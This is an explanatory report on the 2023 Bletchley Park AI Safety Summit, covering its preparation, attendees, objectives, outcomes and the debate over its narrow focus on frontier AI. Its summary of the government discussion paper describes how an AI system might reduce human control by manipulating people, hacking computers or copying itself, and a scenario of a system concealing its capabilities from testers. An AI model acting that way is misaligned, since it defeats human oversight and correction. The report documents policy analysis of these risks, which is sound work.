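# The 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit: What Britain Wanted and What It Got

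## How the summit came about and who attended

The British government, led by the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, who had called the summit, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire on 1 and 2 November 2023. The international conference was about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Ministers and officials from 28 countries took part, along with academics, campaigners, international organisations and the heads of leading AI companies. The G7, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development were already discussing AI, but no earlier international meeting of this kind had been about AI safety.

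### AI and Britain in the spring of 2023

Perrigo (2023), reporting from Bletchley for *TIME* in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, traced the summit back to the release of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT gave many users their first sight of what the newest systems could do, and its popularity drew attention to the once niche idea that AI might one day threaten human existence. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in the training of large AI systems, which many in the industry dismissed as unenforceable. At the end of May, dozens of experts issued a shorter warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (quoted in UKTN, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce*, 2023).

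Matt Clifford, one of the two people who prepared the summit for Sunak, told MPs a week afterwards that its timing also reflected the expected growth in AI investment (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train, and he expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment had so far brought more capability, but neither governments nor developers could predict what a given model would be able to do.

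Britain had a large AI sector but very few leading developers. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, a government announcement from June, ranked the country third in AI behind the United States and China, with the sector providing 50,000 jobs and £3.7 billion a year for the economy. Google DeepMind was based at King's Cross in London but had an American parent. OpenAI and Anthropic, the other two laboratories the government considered most advanced, had opened London offices only in May. Britain had also left the European Union, so it had no seat in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The government presented this as an advantage that let it act faster. Its March 2023 white paper proposed five principles to govern AI, which existing regulators would apply without a new law.

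### What "frontier AI" and "testing" meant

Most AI before the 2020s was narrow, meaning that engineers built each system for one task, such as reading a mammogram, and what it learned did not carry over to other work. Developers train a general-purpose model on a very large and varied body of data, and the same model can then draft a letter, write computer code or answer questions about biology. "Foundation model" means nearly the same thing, but stresses that other people can adapt the model to their own uses.

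The UK government defined "frontier AI" in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and that equal or surpass the strongest models of the day. The definition sets no threshold of size or cost and names no products, so its scope changes with the technology. The government also allowed for some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. Clifford told MPs that the term's meaning was contentious before the preparations began.

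Testing, or evaluating, a model means finding out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. For the dangers that most concerned the summit's organisers, testers try to think like a malicious user. They might ask whether the model could help someone carry out a large cyber-attack or plan a biological attack from start to finish. Clifford called this the hardest part, because testers have to anticipate what a bad actor might try.

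Test results depend on the kind of access testers have. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, at a minimum, governments should test a model in whatever form the public will get it. If a company offers only a chatbot, testing through the chatbot may be enough. If customers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on specialised data, testers need to fine-tune it too. If the company publishes the model in full, testers need all of it. An MP asked whether a model might learn dangerous things from the tests. Clifford answered that ChatGPT did not carry lessons from one session to the next, and that the British testers had "logging-free access", so companies would not use their questions in any later version.

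Until then, companies had done most of this work on their own products. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, mostly with its own staff and a few outside contractors.

### From May to November 2023

The preparations took a little over five months.

- 24 May: Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, with Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records a discussion of risks from disinformation to "existential threats", and of voluntary steps that the laboratories were considering.
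- 7 June: On a visit to Washington, where he was meeting President Joe Biden, Sunak announced that Britain would host the summit in the autumn.
- 18 June: The government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce. It added, in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, that AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.
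- 10 August: Clifford and Jonathan Black became the Prime Minister's Representatives for the summit.
- 24 August: Ministers named the dates and the venue. Their announcement, which Bletchley Park published on its own site, recalled the wartime codebreakers who had worked there, among them Alan Turing, and also Jack Good and Donald Michie, who later wrote extensively on AI.
- 4 September: The UK government published five objectives for the summit and opened formal talks with other countries and some of the companies.
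- 11 to 25 October: The Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society each held a preparatory event for people who would not be in the room.
- 25 to 27 October: The government released a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and Sunak gave a speech on the subject the next day. On the 27th the government published a survey of emerging safety practices, and seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their safety policies.
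- 30 October: Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the federal government when they train potentially dangerous models. Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute in London two days later, as the summit opened.
- 1 and 2 November: The summit took place.
- 9 November: Ministers reported to both Houses in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual" summit within six months, and France would host the next meeting in person a year on.

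### The people who ran it

Sunak had been prime minister for just over a year when the summit opened. Michelle Donelan was Secretary of State at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which organised the event. Smith had held the post in her place during the spring and early summer.

The two Representatives did much of the diplomacy. Clifford came from business. He ran Entrepreneur First, which brings together would-be founders and investors, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research. According to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*, few people from the private sector had ever held such a diplomatic post. Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had also been Britain's "sherpa" for the G7 and the G20, negotiating on the leader's behalf before summits. Clifford's appointment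 covered only the summit, and he left the role on 10 November.

Hogarth, a technology investor, had founded the concert company Songkick and had co-written an annual *State of AI* report since 2018. The government had set up the Taskforce in April with an initial £100 million and modelled it on the body that procured Britain's Covid vaccines. As chair, Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary, and he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. On 7 September ministers renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and they told MPs in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the name reflected its work on the most powerful systems. Its new advisory board included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence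 agency. Clifford joined as vice-chair to link its research to the summit.

### Who attended

The government had planned for about 100 participants, on the ground that the discussion had to be small and focused. About 150 representatives came, by the count in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The official list of confirmed attendees, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names organisations and not individuals:

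| Category | Number on the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, besides Britain | 27 | United States, China, India, France, Kenya, Brazil |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND Corporation, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Mistral, Tencent |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, European Commission, OECD |

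Nine of the governments that attended were not members of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, where richer states had mostly discussed AI. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists them as China, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

The other categories leaned heavily towards the United States and Britain. Of the 40 industry bodies, 20 were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML who lives in Bangalore, asked Perrigo why a supposedly global conversation drew its civil society guests mostly from Britain and America. Roughly three quarters of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the attendee list were based in one of those two countries.

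### The two days

The first day was open to all delegates. After an opening session, they split into eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what different groups should do about them, and the day ended with a panel on AI in education. Most of this took place in private. Outside the gate, a few protesters from the campaign group Pause AI called for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

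The UK government published a summary of each roundtable that evening in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), after going over the points with the chairs. The table gives one point from each summary.

| Subject | Chair | A point from the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister | GPT-4 and its equivalents make attacks slightly easier for less sophisticated people |
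| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean communications minister | Current models pose no existential risk; for future ones the evidence cannot rule it out |
| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | Existing frontier AI already threatens democracy, human rights and equality |
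| Duties of developers | Michelle Donelan | Companies need to improve their safety policies within months |
| Duties of national policymakers | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation can drive innovation |
| Duties of the international community | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate safety research and model evaluations |
| Duties of scientists | Angela McLean, British government chief scientific adviser | The burden of proving safety should stay with those who sell the models |

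On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller session on security and model testing for leaders, companies and experts, with only those governments that Britain regarded as like-minded. The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) scheduled Donelan to reconvene her international counterparts at the same time to agree next steps. Ministers from all 28 countries, including China, were invited to her session. Harris, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were among the best-known people at Bletchley over the two days. Musk's new company xAI was on the guest list, and The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that he would stream a conversation with Sunak on the Thursday night, after the summit ended.

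### What came out of it

Clifford gave MPs four main outcomes:

- In the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement, the 28 countries and the EU described frontier AI and its risks and undertook to work together on them.
- The countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, with Bengio as its chair.
- A group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments would take part in testing the next generation of models before release.
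- South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit. The institute, a permanent public body for testing models and studying their safety, grew out of Hogarth's Taskforce.

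## What the British government wanted from it

The five objectives that the UK government published on 4 September 2023 were:

1. a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them
2. a continuing process for countries to work together on frontier AI safety, in support of national and international frameworks
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
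4. areas where countries might do safety research together, including evaluations of models and new standards
5. a demonstration that developing AI safely would let people everywhere use it for good

Ministers also promised results beyond the discussion. In September they spoke of "practical next steps" and "a roadmap for longer-term action". The UK government (2023) offered "a set of rapid, targeted measures" for AI safety worldwide.

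The government did not say how it would measure success on any of the five objectives, and some were easy to meet as written. The fourth required only "areas for potential collaboration", so a list of topics would have been enough. The table gives a slightly stricter test for each.

| Objective | Met | Partly met | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding of risks | Countries name the same risks and agree which to tackle first | They name the same risks but differ on priorities | No common text, or one without the main AI powers |
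| 2. Continuing process | Further meetings with a set task, linked to national or international rules | Further meetings with little set task | A general promise to stay in touch |
| 3. Measures for organisations | Developers accept a common list of measures | Developers publish measures of their own choosing | Developers undertake nothing in public |
| 4. Joint research | Named projects with people and money behind them | Named areas and some first steps | No agreed areas |
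| 5. AI for good | Examples of safety work making a good use possible | Examples of good uses, with no link to safety | No examples |

### The government's own verdict

The UK government assessed the summit in the Chair's Summary of 2 November, which it issued as host. It wrote that the summit had "addressed" the objectives, without claiming to have met them, and it discussed the first four in pairs.

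As progress on understanding and process, the government pointed to the Bletchley Declaration, which it called an "initial mutual understanding" of frontier AI and its risks, and to the State of the Science report, which every country present had welcomed. Participants thought misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, but they expressed "a range of views" on which risks should come first. By the test in the table, Britain partly met the first objective, understanding, and came closer to meeting the second, process. The next two summits had hosts and rough dates, though what they would decide remained open, and the report gave the countries a shared task, with a writing group and a panel of experts to advise it.

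For company measures and research, the government cited the safety policies that seven companies had published, its own survey of emerging practices, and the plan for testing new models. Each company had written its own policy, so the third objective was only partly met. Countries agreed to develop public testing "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent evaluation, which let each party decide how much it had to do. Participants also agreed that the world needed common standards. The new AISI provided some staff and money for the research objective, at least on the British side.

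The fifth objective, to show how safety work would make beneficial uses of AI possible, produced the least substantial entry. Participants "recognised a shared ambition" and welcomed an exchange of ideas. The only new project was an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, which Britain announced with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others. When ministers reported to the UK Parliament a week later, they added three domestic programmes: £100 million for AI in the life sciences, a £32 million philanthropic partnership for the UK Biobank and £118 million for AI skills. Neither account explained how safety work had made any of the programmes possible.

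In several places the government counted an agreement to talk as a result. Participants had "committed to meet again", and they had agreed to come back to eight "more ambitious policies" at later summits:

- a legal footing for voluntary commitments
- a presumption, in some cases, that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe
- government testing of models early in training
- limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its users
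- testing of AI in the places where people use it, with an infallible off-switch in critical infrastructure
- the risks and benefits of open-source models
- AI interference in elections
- a fair spread of AI's benefits, and protection from its harms

This list was the closest thing to the promised roadmap, but the government gave none of its items a deadline or a lead country. Agreeing to meet again is a fair result for the second objective, which was to set up a process, but a weak one for the third, which was to work out what companies should do.

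Other official assessments were bolder. On the summit's first day, the government announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that the Declaration "fulfils key summit objectives". The next day, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He named the same four achievements that Clifford gave MPs a week later.

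### Aims that were not on the list

Ministers also told Parliament in their report of 9 November that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". None of the five objectives mentions Britain's standing, but Sunak had been open about wanting to raise it.

**A role after Brexit.** In his June *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Four days earlier, beside Biden at the White House, he had repeated the government's point that leaving the EU let Britain move faster on AI (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported hopes of a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Sunak Meets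 with Biden*, from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, also listed a global watchdog among his proposals. By September neither the regulator nor the research centre was among the summit's published objectives.

Observers inferred that Sunak was making up for lost influence. Britain had no place in the Trade and Technology Council, where American and EU officials discussed AI rules, and Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK in His Meeting* (2023) noted that those officials had met in Sweden in May without it. Chris Grey (2023), who writes a blog about Brexit, said the country was suffering from not being "in the room". The Week's *Rishi Sunak's gambit* called it the "cynical view" that Britain was looking for some global significance after Brexit, and also gave the opposing argument that Brexit was partly why Britain could succeed as a watchdog. Sunak denied that British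 influence was waning, and told the BBC that no democracy other than the United States could match Britain's AI companies, investment and research. The observers' inference still has good support, because Sunak himself raised the doubts about Britain after Brexit when he stood beside Biden.

**Investment and offices.** Sunak said at London Tech Week that his goal was to make Britain the best country in the world to start, grow and invest in technology businesses, and that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". But Britain's AI industry attracted only $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a third of China's total and less than a tenth of America's, according to Stanford University figures in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). However, OpenAI's new London office was its first abroad.

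The government wanted Britain to be seen as a science and technology power. Sunak told the Tech Week audience that Britain had created 134 "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, in a decade, the third-highest total in the world. He also claimed that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government. A summit at Bletchley Park, with American and Chinese ministers as guests, could promote that image abroad.

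**Sunak's legacy.** Sunak ended the Tech Week speech with a letter from the 1830s in which Charles Babbage thanked the Chancellor for funding his difference engine, a forerunner of the computer. Sunak hoped that researchers visiting the British Library in 200 years would find that his own government had shown the same courage. At Bletchley he spoke of "an extraordinary legacy of hope and opportunity" for future generations.

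While Sunak talked about the legacy of his government and his country, observers discussed his own career. Bloomberg noted that, judging by the polls, the coming session of Parliament could be his government's last. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Matthew Gill (2023) described Sunak as a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy" and perhaps the other on his future. Gill mentioned speculation that Sunak might follow Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, to Silicon Valley, but did not claim to know whether Sunak had that in mind.

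### The speech of 26 October

Sunak gave the fullest public account of how these aims fitted together in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, six days before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began by warning that AI might make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely and extreme case, people might lose control of it altogether. He quoted the experts' warning about extinction, then said the public did not need to lose sleep over it yet.

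Sunak argued that the only people testing AI for safety were the companies that made it, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework" while they competed to build the best models fastest. He said only governments could properly assess threats to national security. Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because it had a presumption in favour of innovation and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He therefore announced the AI Safety Institute so that the state could learn to test models itself. He argued that Britain also needed the summit because AI crosses borders.

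Sunak wanted the summit to produce a first international statement on the nature of the risks, a global expert panel to write a report on the science, and closer partnerships with companies and other countries on testing. A week later he could claim all three. But these aims are an easier test of the summit's success than the September objectives, because by the time he stated them British officials had been talking to other governments for more than seven weeks and probably knew what they could get.

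Sunak then said that sharing AISI's work with the world was right economically as well as morally, because leadership in safe AI would attract "even more of the new jobs and investment". He gave no evidence that developers choose a country for its safety institutions. He went on to list other kinds of attractions: low taxes on investment, visas for entrepreneurs, easy access to capital, and almost £1 billion of public money for a supercomputer.

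### The conversation with Elon Musk

Sunak interviewed Musk on the evening of 2 November at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London, before an audience of business leaders. A few hours earlier Musk had posted a cartoon mocking politicians who professed to take AI risks seriously at the summit (Henshall, 2023, *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*), but the two men were friendly on stage.

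Sunak got several things he wanted. According to the lightly edited transcript in Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*, Musk named the San Francisco Bay Area and London as the two leading centres of AI development. He compared government to the referee that every sport needs, and called China's presence at the summit essential. When he said governments could do much good by understanding AI and warning the public, even without powers of enforcement, Sunak replied, "Well, hopefully we can do better than that."

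Sunak also used the occasion to promote Britain to entrepreneurs. According to LBC's *Sunak branded 'out of touch' for saying people should give up pay* (2023), he said he wanted to "transpose" the culture of places like Silicon Valley to Britain, and suggested that people should be more willing to give up a regular salary to start a company.

The left-leaning *New Statesman* described the air at the event as "thick with embarrassment". The magazine questioned the theory that Sunak was auditioning for a technology job and argued that he was more likely trying to remain prime minister by appealing to the many Conservative Leave voters who called themselves "anti-woke". Freddy Gray called the talk "essentially banal" in *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi*, published in the conservative *Spectator*.

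Gill objected that a prime minister had interviewed a businessman on the businessman's own social media platform, asked for his predictions, and sought his approval for inviting China. Gill also said Sunak had not challenged Musk's claims that work would become optional and that AI would replace human friendship. To an outsider, Gill wrote, this might seem to "devalue the office of PM", and it was fair to ask whether Downing Street had needed to give Musk so much control of the framing. Gill was too harsh on one point, because Henshall reported that Sunak did answer Musk on jobs, saying that work gives people purpose. On AI friends, Sunak only called Musk's answer surprising and worth reflecting on.

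Gill still judged the summit a success for Sunak, measured against narrow aims. Harris, the European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the heads of the main AI laboratories had come, and the row over China had not spoiled it. Television news had shown driverless cars and possible cancer cures instead of mass unemployment. He wrote that two weeks earlier the results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He doubted that voters would notice, and thought British influence on AI might already have peaked.

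### Where the aims conflicted

The first objective was to persuade other governments that action was needed, while the fifth objective and the search for investment required enthusiasm about AI. Sunak tried to do both in the October speech. The cheerful television coverage that Gill counted as a win for him did more to build enthusiasm than to persuade governments to act.

Britain also wanted to lead on AI safety, but it depended on the United States, where most of the leading developers were based. Sunak went to Washington in June to seek Biden's support. During the week of the summit, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told delegates that "we will compete as nations". Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "cut across the summit" with announcements of their own. A British official replied that the Americans had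 told Britain about their new AI safety institute months before.

Grey had pointed in June to another difficulty: a party that disliked regulation at home would not be a credible leader of regulation abroad.

The hardest conflict was over the laboratories, which Sunak wanted both to invest in Britain and to submit to inspection. He argued that the two went together because "the future of AI is safe AI". That may be true in the long run, if customers come to avoid unsafe products. But in 2023 the companies were giving British testers access voluntarily, and Sunak boasted that they had trusted no other country with as much. A government in that position has reason to be careful about publishing a harsh finding, since the company can withdraw its models from testing and open its next office elsewhere.

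## Choosing to discuss only the most advanced AI

Britain's first objective was a shared understanding of the risks, so the government had to decide which risks the summit would cover. It limited the summit to frontier AI, the most advanced models, and mainly to the gravest harms. It could have covered every harm that AI causes, or everything frontier models might do to people, from taking their jobs to helping someone engineer a virus. The government explained its choice in an introduction to the summit, published on 25 September 2023 and updated on 31 October.

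The UK government began with a very broad definition of AI safety: preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological or economic, and whether it fell on one person or on the whole world. It then named two categories of risk for the summit:

- **Misuse:** someone with bad intentions uses new AI capabilities to help with a biological attack or a cyber-attack, to develop dangerous technology or to interfere with critical systems.
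- **Loss of control:** an advanced system does not follow the values and intentions of the people responsible for it.

The government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's own rules. It did not mention privacy. It wrote that it did not mean to minimise these risks and that Britain was already considering them through its March white paper.

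### Reasons for the narrow scope

The government said it limited the summit to the most advanced AI to complement work elsewhere, not repeat it. The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7, through its Hiroshima AI Process, were already working on other risks from AI. For a two-day meeting of about 100 people, that was a sensible division of labour. But it left bias and job losses mostly to bodies in which invited countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia had little say.

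A summit with both American and Chinese ministers also needed a subject that rivals could discuss. Governments that disagree about censorship and surveillance can all want to stop a terrorist from making a virus, and CSIS singled out biosecurity as a common concern in international governance. Clifford found similar common ground on loss of control. He said in the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford* that the risks people in China wanted to talk about were "extremely similar" to those on the forums of effective altruism, a Western movement that had worried about AI catastrophe for years. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, he saw a presentation that covered autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human help.

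This common ground mattered to the result. The University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) noted that headlines had focused on China, the EU and the United States signing one declaration when they seemed to agree on very little else. The common ground also lasted, and a year later, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), China's premier and foreign minister had both called for measures to prevent loss of human control. Agreement among rivals is a plausible motive for the summit's scope, but the evidence for it is only indirect. The government did not give it as a reason in its introduction, and Clifford was describing what he had noticed, not why ministers had set the scope.

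The narrow scope also suited a government that was courting technology investors. In *Matt Clifford*, an official question-and-answer page, Clifford was asked whether talk of risk would discourage start-ups. He replied that the summit was about frontier AI, which only a small number of companies were building.

### The discussion paper

A week before the summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a survey of the evidence for delegates to use. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticizes exaggerated claims about AI. The government said the paper represented neither its policy nor the reviewers' views.

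The paper covered more topics than the summit. Its first heading was "societal harms", most of which the government had left to other forums. Officials described how AI could fill the internet with plausible falsehoods, disrupt the labour market and magnify bias. A model learns bias from text that reflects past injustice, and deleting race or gender from its training data rarely helps, because the model can infer them from names and places.

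On the risk of misuse, officials discussed biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and disinformation. Models could already give some laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. No study had compared this help with what a person could find through an ordinary web search, so nobody knew how much danger the models added. In cyber security, models saved skilled attackers time but often gave wrong or useless answers. Officials could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end.

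Officials described two ways in which people might lose control of AI. In the first, organisations gradually hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and their competitors are doing the same, until taking the decisions back becomes too costly or risky. In the second, an AI system itself acts to reduce human control. It would need a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions, or from a training flaw that gave the system an unintended goal, since many goals are easier to reach without human interference. The system might reduce human control by manipulating people, hacking computers or copying itself. Officials saw early signs of the first two abilities in existing models, but no model could yet copy itself and survive on its own. They called catastrophe by this route a "hypothetical and hotly disputed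 risk".

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote a companion paper after consulting more than 50 experts. In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), its officials reported estimates of when developers might build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most mental tasks. The estimates ran from 2025 to 2070 to never. The officials cautioned that many of the people who thought it imminent had a commercial interest in it. They then set out five scenarios for 2030:

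| Scenario | The most advanced AI in 2030 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers combine several systems into highly autonomous agents | Accidents and attacks, with developers hard to hold to account |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Fairly narrow systems automate work in some sectors | Unemployment, inequality and a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers sell moderately capable systems | Fraud, voice cloning and other crime that overwhelm the authorities |
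| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence | Testers cannot tell whether the system is concealing what it can do |
| AI disappoints | Systems have improved little and need close supervision | Errors, misuse and disillusioned investors |

The officials said their scenarios were not predictions. The officials left out new government interventions and any largely benign future because they wanted ministers to test policies against difficult conditions. The scenarios therefore do not indicate how likely a good outcome was.

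The government's own scientific advisers seriously qualified the case for the summit's scope. They wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat to humanity from future frontier AI, but that many experts thought it very unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to gain control over something like weapons or finance and also defeat attempts to stop it. They added that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and that work on today's harms would probably be good preparation for later ones.

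### What the roundtables concluded

The summaries the UK government published on the first evening show the same alarm and doubt. The misuse group expected the dangers to grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain, and thought companies' safeguards would not be enough without government action. The group on unpredictable advances warned that developers could not foresee everything a model might do once it was connected to other software, and said the potential benefits did not justify rushing the tests.

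The loss-of-control group went furthest in its proposals. It thought existing systems were relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. Even so, it suggested that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development, provided they could stop bad actors from evading the rules. It also thought that people should never leave certain decisions to AI.

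This group stated that there is "currently insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". British officials had used almost exactly those words in the annex a week earlier. The delegates may well have agreed with the statement, but it is weak evidence that they reached the conclusion independently.

The fourth group, on AI in society, focused on what governments could do immediately. Its members wanted them to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, test models in the settings where people used them, and set a standard through their own purchasing. Other groups also raised wider harms. The group on national policy called for action on existing as well as emerging risks, and the scientists warned about concentrated power and the exclusion of many languages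 and regions. The roundtable on developers' duties, which Donelan chaired, concluded that company policies did not remove the need for governments to set standards and regulate. Six days earlier, Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

### The case against the narrow scope

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, had coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the main American union federation. They called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, including those who had been fired because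 of an algorithm, judged unfavourably by an automated profile when they applied for a loan, or subjected to biometric surveillance or discredited forms of predictive policing.

The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which is close to what the Government Office for Science had just told ministers. They also wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have an equal say in the summit and the work after it. Kate Bell of the TUC said unions and wider civil society had been denied proper representation.

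The letter's other charge was that the companies building frontier systems were now seeking to shape the rules. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said the government had let businesses that profit from AI "set the UK's agenda". The government acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI drew partly on definitions from companies, and its representatives had begun talking to leading developers about three weeks before it published the scope. The companies therefore had an opportunity to influence the choice, but that does not show they set it. They also did not all want the same thing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Meta's representatives turned up in force to make the optimists' case against dwelling on existential risk.

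Martin thought the summit a very good idea, but he shared some of the critics' worries. One was regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain. New rules can be expensive to follow, so large companies may welcome them as a barrier to smaller rivals. He also recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came while paying less attention to the flawed software behind everyday theft and disruption. He feared that hype about extinction would divert limited effort in the same way.

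The most prominent criticism came from a guest, US Vice President Kamala Harris, who spoke at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyber-attacks and biological weapons were profound threats that demanded global action. She then asked what "existential" meant to particular people, such as an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake pictures, and a young father in prison because biased facial recognition misidentified him. She also suggested that disinformation could be existential for democracy. Safety therefore had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

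Harris was disputing the list of harms, but her examples are also relevant to which systems the summit should have discussed. An insurer's algorithm and a facial recognition program are usually narrow AI, as are most of the tools in the unions' examples. Even if Britain had added every kind of harm to the agenda, it would still have missed these cases if it discussed only frontier models.

### The government's reply

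Sunak did not quarrel with Harris in public. Her *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister* (2023) records that he called her speech "incredibly significant" when he spoke to her in Downing Street the same day.

The government answered its critics most fully in its account of the preparations, which it updated the day after the letter. It pointed to 24 events before the summit, where participants had raised deepfakes, job losses, bias and autonomous weapons. The government reported that participants broadly agreed with the risks on the summit's agenda, but it warned that the account did not represent a consensus, and it did not say how many people had wanted a different agenda. It promised that the new AI Safety Institute would examine "social harms like bias and disinformation" as well as cyber and biological threats.

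The programme itself contained two concessions. The UK government gave one of the eight roundtables to AI's effects on society, including bias, elections, crime and global inequality, and ended the first day with the panel on education. It announced both on 16 October, two weeks before the letter, so they cannot have been a response to it. The roundtable was a real concession, since it produced some of the day's strongest language, but it was one session in eight and dealt only with frontier AI.

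After the summit, officials distinguished less sharply between safety risks and other harms. When the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, Clifford answered, "I think it is a safety risk." The Declaration also mentioned wider harms, and one academic critic of the agenda wrote in The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* that earlier worries that it was too narrow had proved "somewhat misplaced".

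### Later evidence

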